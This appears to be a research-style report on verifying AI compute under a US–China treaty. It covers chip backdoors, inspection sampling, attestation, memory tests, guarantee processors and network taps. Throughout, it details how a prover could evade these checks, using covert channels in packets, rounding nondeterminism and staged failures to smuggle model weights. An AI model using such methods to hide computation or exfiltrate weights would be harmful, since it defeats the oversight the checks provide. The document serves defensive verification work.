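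The researchers used such swaps to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small processor core. The backdoor lets an ordinary program gain privileges it shouldn't have, and it doesn't show up in the kind of images they studied. One person with access to a foundry's files could make the swaps.

This is a serious problem, but a treaty could deal with part of it. The lookalike pairs can be identified in advance, and Dorschel and colleagues say that designers could avoid them with very little increase in chip area or loss of speed. The two states could require that the circuits they plan to inspect use only cells that look different from one another.

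Changes to a chip's dopants are even harder to see. Dopants are small amounts of other elements that chipmakers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a Trojan that alters only the dopants and leaves the layout unchanged, which makes it nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues mention imaging techniques that can make dopants visible, but expect them to be expensive and difficult to apply to a whole chip.

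Both microscope studies also assume that the designer was honest and that somebody tampered with the design on its way to the foundry or inside it. The treaty problem is harder because the designer may be dishonest too. Leading accelerators also have much smaller features than any of the four test chips. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, without success.

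### How many chips to open

If a fraction $f$ of the chips have been altered and inspectors open $n$ chips at random, the probability that they find at least one altered chip is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

Each chip has a chance of $1-f$ of being clean, so $(1-f)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ are clean. If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and inspectors open 300, then

$$P = 1-0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

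The formula assumes that the fleet is much larger than the sample and that inspectors always recognise an altered chip.

The sample doesn't have to grow with the fleet, so at the H100's price of $30,000, destroying 300 chips costs $9 million whether the prover has 100,000 chips or a million. For a large fleet, that is a small part of the total cost.

Harack and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that no known method can prove two chips are identical, so a state that tests dozens of chips and finds them clean still can't be sure about the others. They also say that how much this matters depends on the threat. As with broken seals, random inspections would probably expose a large hidden training run, because it needs many altered chips, but would probably miss one altered chip that can read everyone's unencrypted data inside a secure group of GPUs. If only four of 10,000 chips are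 altered, opening 300 gives about an 11 per cent chance of finding one.

Checking chips against the agreed design can't reveal a flaw in the design itself, however many chips are checked. Suppose the design's random number generator can produce only $2^{32}$ different keys, about 4.3 billion. Anyone who knows about the flaw can try them all on an ordinary computer. Inspectors could open 300 chips, or all of them, and find that every one matches the declared design. Finding this flaw requires studying the design, and even formal verification would miss it if the specification didn't say how many different keys there should be.

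Speed is another constraint because modern chips can have up to 100 layers, some of which are harder to photograph than others. *Two Countermeasures* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could work in parallel by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, photographing many samples at once, and using microscopes with many electron beams. The first method makes inspectors less likely to find an alteration. If an alteration is visible in only one layer out of 100, and inspectors look at just one layer of each chip, their chance of finding it with 300 chips falls from 95 per cent to about 3 per cent. They would need about 30,000 chips, costing $900 million, to get back to 95 per cent.

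### Inspecting only the security module

Inspectors can save much more work by examining less of each chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, but most of them do arithmetic or store data and have nothing to do with attestation. The metering proposal that Ansari describes uses security blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, or less than one two-millionth of the H100's total. The full proposal has 10,000 of these blocks, which together make up about half a per cent of the chip's transistors.

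The searchers in the microscope contest raised about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, a security module with a million cells would produce around 330 false alarms, which a team of engineers could check by hand, while an accelerator with 10 billion cells would produce more than 3 million.

The openly published security modules described earlier would be a natural starting point, because both states could study them before agreeing to anything.

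The inspectors also have to check the circuits outside the module. Suppose the module hashes the firmware as it arrives from memory. A rigged circuit outside the module could send the module the approved firmware and send different code to the processor. The module would then sign a false report even though it was working correctly. The inspection therefore has to cover the path from the memory to the processor, the first-stage code, and every connection that could read the key or bypass the module. A producer can make this easier by keeping those connections few and simple.

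Another option is to put the security functions on a separate chip with larger features. Harack and colleagues say inspectors can reliably image such simple chips, although the chips would be too slow for AI work. But a separate chip can monitor less of what happens inside the accelerator, so it would have to rely more on the data passing between the two.

### Help without trust

All of these checks let the United States verify Huawei's claims instead of believing them, but most still need Huawei's help:

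| Task | What the producer has to do | What replaces trust in the producer |
|---|---|---|
| Build the reporting feature | Add it to the chip | Inspection of the design and of sampled chips |
| Make and certify keys | Admit inspectors to the factory | Random numbers and signatures from both states |
| Set reference values | Supply the firmware | A start-up that both states emulate |
| Check the circuits | Disclose the design and layout | Microscope images of sampled chips |

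The last row is the hardest to negotiate. Harack and colleagues expect intense opposition from chip designers and foundries, whose lead over competitors depends partly on trade secrets. These companies' governments may also regard the secrets as important to national security. The industry has already resisted location checks, which are much less intrusive.

Without the design files, inspectors could still photograph a chip and try to reconstruct its circuits. They could do this for a small module, but they would have to work out what each circuit was for, and they couldn't easily tell a backdoor from an odd but innocent design choice.

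Baker and colleagues offer some reasons why producers might agree to disclosure. Customers may have more confidence in a product that outsiders have examined, and thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs, so there may be less left to protect. A verifier would not need disclosure if it used a designer and foundry that it already trusted. The US Department of Defense has a programme for trusted foundries, but the Chinese government is unlikely to trust those foundries too.

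The most promising compromise is for both countries to use the same openly designed security module. NVIDIA and Huawei would then only have to disclose how they connected it to their accelerators. This would work for new chips, but not for the millions already in use, which lack such a module.

The United States and China could each order their own companies to cooperate, and each would have a reason to if the other did too. A smaller country that buys its chips from abroad has much less leverage. If the producer refuses to disclose anything, that country has to trust another state's inspection or use devices that don't rely on the chip's own report.

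## Checking chips from outside when the producer does not help

Suppose Huawei refuses to add a reporting feature to its accelerators or disclose their design, but China still lets American inspectors bring equipment into its data centres. The inspectors could give the unmodified chips tasks whose answers and timing they can check, attach a monitoring processor, or record the data passing through the cables. Like the chips' own reports, these methods cannot find a hidden data centre.

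### A checksum against the clock

Software-based attestation relies on a chip's speed instead of a secret key. The verifier sends the chip a small program and a nonce. The program calculates a checksum over its own code, starting from the nonce, and the verifier checks both the checksum and the time it took. A cheater who has altered the program can still get the right checksum by reading from a clean copy of the code, but redirecting the reads takes extra time.

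Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, applied this idea to NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU without a confidential mode. Their system works in four steps:

1. An enclave on the server's CPU acts as the verifier. It sends the program to the GPU, with a separate random number for each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations.
2. The program reads its own code in an unpredictable order and mixes each piece into the checksum. It occupies all the multiprocessors and their registers (the GPU's fastest memory), so any other program running at the same time would slow it down.
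3. The enclave repeats the calculation on the CPU, compares the results and checks that the GPU was fast enough.
4. The enclave and the GPU use the checksum as a short-lived secret to agree on an encryption key. The GPU then hashes the kernel that the verifier wants to run, and runs it straight away.

The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average. The researchers set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds, which a GPU running the unaltered checksum would exceed about once in 200 runs. They then added one useless instruction to the program's 428-instruction loop, and even the fastest altered run took 0.4966 seconds. After the check, the verifier's kernel ran at its normal speed.

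This version of the program had no defence against a trick in which the GPU runs altered code while calculating the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the program must rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. But the A100 reloads rewritten instructions slowly, so the program used only 75 per cent of the GPU's peak speed, which left idle time that a cheater could use. An extra loop brought the figure back to 100 per cent, but the enclave's side of the calculation then took between 8 and 39 minutes, depending on the CPU. So Ivanov and colleagues have not shown a practical version that both blocks the trick and detects a single added instruction.

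The method also suits the treaty poorly. SAGE works only if the Intel enclave, the GPU's driver and the GPU's hardware can be trusted, and China would control all three in a Chinese data centre. The Americans would at least need their own timing device inside the server. They would also need to know the chip's true speed. One added instruction lengthened the run by about 0.7 per cent, so a chip running 1 per cent faster than the Americans believed could hide the extra instruction. Finally, they would have to write the fastest possible program for an accelerator that Huawei had not documented. Ivanov and colleagues, working without NVIDIA's help, found this very difficult even on an NVIDIA GPU.

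### Filling the memory

A memory test checks whether a chip has room for undeclared data. Suppose an accelerator has 80 GB of memory and the verifier can send it 50 GB a second. The verifier fills the memory in 1.6 seconds with random data, which cannot be compressed, and then requests blocks from random positions. If the accelerator has discarded some of the data, its chance of escaping detection is calculated the same way as for random inspections of chips.

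An accelerator that discarded 10 per cent would free 8 GB, enough for a model with 4 billion 16-bit weights. It would pass 50 requests with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent. If it discarded 1 per cent, it would pass 50 requests about 60 per cent of the time, and the verifier would need around 525 requests to catch it as reliably. The verifier can generate the data from a secret seed and regenerate any block later, so it doesn't have to store the 80 GB.

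The accelerator could also cheat by moving some of the data to another server and fetching a block when the verifier requests it, so the verifier times the replies. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, estimates that reading a server's own main memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds and that fetching data from another server adds one to two microseconds. A timing device right beside the server should be able to detect that difference, but Cankaya knows of nobody who has demonstrated it. It is simpler to unplug the network cables during the test.

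Testing a whole group of servers takes longer than 1.6 seconds if all the data must pass through one cable. Two hundred accelerators hold 16 TB, which takes 21 minutes to send at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya likewise expects that testing the working memory of a group this size would take tens of minutes, and testing its solid-state disks would take hours.

A verifier could use the test to wipe a cluster before a declared job, so that no forbidden model is left over from an earlier job. But the test interrupts the owner's work and shows only what was in memory at that moment. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun early experiments with this kind of wiping.

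### A second processor beside the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a separate chip, called a guarantee processor, to monitor the accelerator continuously. It would sit between the accelerator and everything outside it, where it could read the data and instructions travelling in both directions. A secure enclosure of the kind described earlier would hold both chips, and the combination is called flexHEG. The guarantee processor's design would be public, so each state could examine it even if the accelerator's design remained secret.

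Suppose China wants to show the United States that it trained a model with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations. The guarantee processor beside each accelerator counts the operations that accelerator performs for the training run. The processors share their counts over encrypted links and add them up, and one signs a certificate showing only that the sum was below the limit. The United States learns neither the exact number nor anything about the model.

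The guarantee processor can be much slower than the accelerator because it only has to check samples of the work. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about half a per cent of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 multiprocessors. In their preferred design, called an interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator's own reports of its work.

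What a guarantee processor can read depends on where it sits:

| Position | What it could read | Can owners add it to existing servers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's main chip | Potentially everything | No | Needs the producer's help and several years |
| Inside the accelerator's memory stacks | Weights and other working data | No | Memory makers are still developing stacks with processors |
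| In a replacement network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Yes | Misses direct traffic between GPUs in the same server |
| In a spare expansion slot | Possibly the accelerator's memory | Yes | A skilled attacker may be able to falsify what it reads |
| In a replacement server-management module | Power use, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Yes | Data don't have to pass through it |
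| At an external power sensor | Power use | Yes | Reveals the computation only indirectly |

The network card is the most promising place to check chips under the treaty because traffic between servers has to pass through it and customers can already replace it. Amazon, for example, uses its own network cards in some NVIDIA systems. But the card can read the accelerator's memory only if the accelerator allows it. NVIDIA's GPUs allow it except in confidential mode. The Americans would have to find out whether Huawei's chips do.

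The guarantee processor is also a chip, so it could contain a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne suggest making its design public, inspecting it under a microscope, and using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. With an FPGA, a dishonest factory would struggle to predict where to put a useful backdoor. Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept any result that two of them agree on.

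An existing flexHEG prototype measures power use in detail, and an operator can't easily falsify those measurements without altering the hardware. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes an operator who chooses the number formats, the values in the calculation, the clock speed and the idle periods. All of these affect the energy an operation uses, so the same meter reading can fit different amounts of computation. The paper also has to assume that the declared job really ran, because a meter can't confirm it. Power readings are therefore better for cross-checking other evidence than for counting operations.

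Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to check only simpler rules.

### Recording everything that leaves the building

Network taps can check the messages leaving a data centre without involving the accelerator. A secret training run is of little use to China unless the finished weights or the model's answers can leave the data centre. If every outgoing message has to match a declared computation, they are hard to get out.

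Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a gateway for this purpose. It sits where traffic enters and leaves the data centre, usually just inside the point where the operator decrypts messages from customers. When the data centre answers a customer's question, the gateway handles the outgoing packets as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message. For example, a computer that opens a connection can usually choose from about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice could encode nearly 15 bits.
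2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.
3. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own records to make sure that the verifier's equipment isn't leaking anything.

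The prover keeps the full data, and the verifier keeps hashes of it. The verifier can later choose any hash and demand the data it was computed from.

Some header fields have to be random for security, but whoever chose the random values could use them to send a message. The two sides therefore choose them together. The prover commits to a secret number $a$ and the verifier to a secret number $b$. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway uses

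$$r = a \oplus b$$

where $\oplus$ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Neither side can steer the result because each has to commit before seeing the other's number.

With this design, each state relies on its own chips and checks the other's output through splitters, so the two don't need a processor that both trust. The simplest splitters are made of fused glass fibres. Inspectors from both sides can examine these under a microscope, which is far easier than inspecting an accelerator.

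Cankaya's design for MIRI uses similar taps but smaller boundaries. For inference, each boundary would enclose a few hundred accelerators, so the heavy traffic between them would stay inside and the taps would record mostly prompts, answers and files. The prover would also keep a manifest of which hashes belong to which job.

Training is harder to check because the accelerators in one run may fill a whole building and exchange data constantly. The boundary would have to enclose all of them, or the verifier would have to tap the much faster links between them. Cankaya thinks taps on those links would probably have to record random samples of the traffic. Amodo Design is investigating whether splitters work reliably at such speeds.

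### Speed, storage and encryption

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the traffic for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. If the data centre sends each token in a separate message of about 200 bytes, the outgoing traffic is

$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 200 = 4 \times 10^{10} \text{ bytes per second}$$

or 40 GB a second. Keeping a year of it would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. For the company with 10,000 GPUs in the earlier example, the drives would cost about €2.25 million, around 1 per cent of the price of the GPUs. The real cost could be much lower, since putting several tokens in one message or compressing the data would save most of the space.

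Hashing at this speed should also be affordable. The researchers calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second, more than the 320 that this data centre would produce. Their own Python simulation of the gateway handled only 39 megabits a second, so they rely on evidence that other engineers have built much faster components of a similar kind.

A verifier could work out the prover's secrets from hashes that each cover too little data. If each hash covered one token in a standard message, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens the model can produce and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier with one fast hashing chip could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would solve this.

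Encryption is a bigger obstacle. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway can hash the encrypted data and the prover can save the encryption keys, so that a verification cluster could decrypt a sample later. But a prover that chooses its own keys could hide messages in them, so the two sides might have to generate the keys together.

This may also conflict with confidential computing. In the private AI services described earlier, the operator isn't supposed to have the customer's prompt or the key that decrypts it, so it couldn't give either to a verifier. The operator would have to change its promise to customers or move the verifier's checks inside the protected environment, where the verifier would have to trust the chip producer again.

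### Re-running a sample on a trusted cluster

The hashes show what data left the building but not which computation produced it. To find out, the verifier selects some of the hashes and has the trusted cluster repeat the computation behind them. In Cankaya's design, this cluster is inside the prover's data centre and has at least three separate groups of computers. The prover trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.

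A check on one answer would go like this:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hash over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the matching data, the model's weights and the details of how it ran the model.
3. Each group of computers hashes the data to confirm the match, then runs the model on the same prompt.
4. Each group compares its result with the original answer and tests whether the job complied with the rules.
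5. If all the groups agree, the cluster releases a short verdict. If they disagree, it releases nothing and the two sides investigate.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that when several parties run the same computation and have a procedure for settling disputes, only one of them needs to be honest. The parties therefore have to be independent, since a flaw in a shared component could corrupt them all.

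A computer simple enough for the Americans to trust completely would probably be too slow to run a large model. Cankaya would let it pass the calculation to an ordinary fast accelerator while withholding the prover's original answer, so that a rigged accelerator couldn't fake a match.

The same sampling arithmetic applies here. If 0.1 per cent of the answers are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the company's 10,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second and the average answer has 1,000 tokens, they produce about 1.7 billion answers a day, so the verifier would check fewer than one in 500,000. One GPU running at the same speed could repeat the 3,000 answers in 25 minutes, although it would take longer if it ran them one at a time.

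If the company replaced 0.1 per cent of its answers with encoded weights, at about 17 bits per token, it could smuggle out 3.7 GB a day. Smuggling out a 1 TB model at that rate would take nine months, and the company would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through each day's checks.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the trusted cluster unnecessary. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. The verifier doesn't have to trust anyone's hardware, but the proof is slow to produce. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, one of the faster systems, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. Proving 3,000 such samples would take one A100 about 28 days, or 28 of them one day. That is practical for a data centre, but frontier models are much larger, and these proofs work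 with whole numbers instead of the rounded decimals that accelerators use.

### When the same calculation gives different answers

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition, even on ordinary computers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many customers' prompts it is processing together. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers even when nobody is cheating. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference may change which one the model chooses, and so the text that follows.

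If the verifier tolerates these differences, a dishonest prover can use them to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues use results from Rinberg and colleagues (2025), who re-ran a 30-billion-parameter model called Qwen3 with the same random seeds as the original. They found that less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum possible hidden information could get through, or roughly 0.1 bits per token. That is a reduction of at least 200 times compared with an unchecked cluster, but a large data centre produces a lot of tokens:

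| | 10,000 GPUs | 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 20 million | 400 million |
| Hidden data per second | 2 megabits | 40 megabits |
| Time to smuggle out a 1 TB model | 46 days | Under 3 days |

These are worst cases, in which the GPUs work at full capacity and the prover manipulates every answer. Even so, the company could finish within the three months that the regulator wants to check, and the re-runs would not flag anything.

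The solution is to make the re-run match exactly. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a 2025 study from Thinking Machines Lab showed that inference can give results identical down to the last bit if the hardware, the kernels and the number of prompts processed together are the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek published kernels for one of its large models whose results don't depend on how many prompts the GPU processes together. DeepSeek says these kernels slow inference only slightly, which suggests that exact results are practical in a commercial service.

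The verifier might not have the same hardware, or might not trust it. Cankaya describes two ways to deal with this. Verde, a system from 2025, got identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU by fixing the order of the additions and using 32-bit arithmetic. Cankaya's 2026 emulator imitates the original GPU's rounding in software, so the prover can keep its usual settings as long as it records them. The emulator has reproduced the results of Qwen3 4B, a small model, but is not yet efficient.

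Some claims can be checked without an exact match. A 2025 method called DiFR runs the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again. It can detect whether the prover used a more heavily quantised model than it declared. That may be enough for a regulator who only wants to know which model ran, but it isn't enough to stop the prover from hiding data in the answers.

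### Wires nobody has tapped

Taps work only if the data have no other way out. China could lay an extra fibre, hide a radio in a server, or send signals through the power lines, the cooling system or the sound of the fans. The verifier therefore needs guards, cable inspections and sensors around the building. Cankaya also recommends filters on the power lines and jammers against hidden radio signals. Suitable power filters exist, but they are made in small numbers, mostly by hand.

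Cankaya thinks it would be realistic to limit these hidden channels to less than a kilobit a second. At that speed, a 1 TB model would take more than 250 years to leak out, but a compressed 500-word answer, at less than 10,000 bits, would take ten seconds. The taps could therefore protect much better against the theft of a large model than against a few officials asking a secret model important questions.

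The prover can also send information by pretending that its equipment has failed. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have around 96 unexpected failures a day at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 training. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the prover could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly a kilobit a day, by choosing when each answer breaks off. The verifier could check the records for suspicious failure rates.

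Traffic into the data centre is even harder to control, because customers can send any text or pictures they like. The gateway's design doesn't prevent the trick described earlier, in which a forbidden model's weights are brought in disguised as customers' data. It also doesn't directly prevent a secret job inside the cluster. To find one, the verifier would have to combine the re-runs with compute accounting.

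Finally, the verifier's own equipment could leak the prover's secrets. The risk is greater in the trusted cluster than in the rest of the data centre, because the trusted cluster works directly on the weights and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Cankaya expects the cluster to be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard.

### How the outside methods compare with the chip's own report

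| Method | What it can show | Precision | Works with existing servers? | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own report | Firmware and settings | Exact hashes | Yes, on chips that support it | The chip producer |
| Timed checksum | One kernel at one moment | One added instruction in the best test | Yes, with a new program for each type of chip | The chip's stated speed, the driver and the timing device |
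| Memory test | Whether undeclared data fill part of the memory | Improves with more requests | Yes, with some downtime | The timing device, or the disconnected cables |
| Guarantee processor | Data entering and leaving the accelerator | Potentially exact | Yes, as a replacement network card | The guarantee processor and its enclosure |
| Power meter | Total power use | Low | Yes | The meter |
| Taps and re-runs | All traffic across the boundary, and how the prover produced a sample of it | Exact if the computation repeats exactly | Yes | The verifier's own computers, the splitters and the guards |

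Only the last method can check the model and the data without relying on any chip that the prover or its suppliers made. But it requires the verifier to control a whole building, whereas a chip can sign a report anywhere. A verifier that used both approaches would be much harder to deceive, because they fail in different ways. For example, a stolen key would let the prover forge a GPU's report but wouldn't change the traffic that the taps recorded.

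Most of the parts exist. Ivanov and colleagues ran their checksum on an A100, and the flexHEG power-measurement prototype works. Germany's main stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to tap and record its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. A treaty would probably need a version built into fixed circuits, which nobody has made.

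Nobody has built any of the complete systems: the gateway with its splitters and cross-checks, the three-party trusted cluster, or a guarantee processor that controls an accelerator's data path. Cankaya and colleagues think a small demonstration of their design would need only one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. They expect that a small team of engineers could build the gateway in a few months, after which specialists should try to break it.
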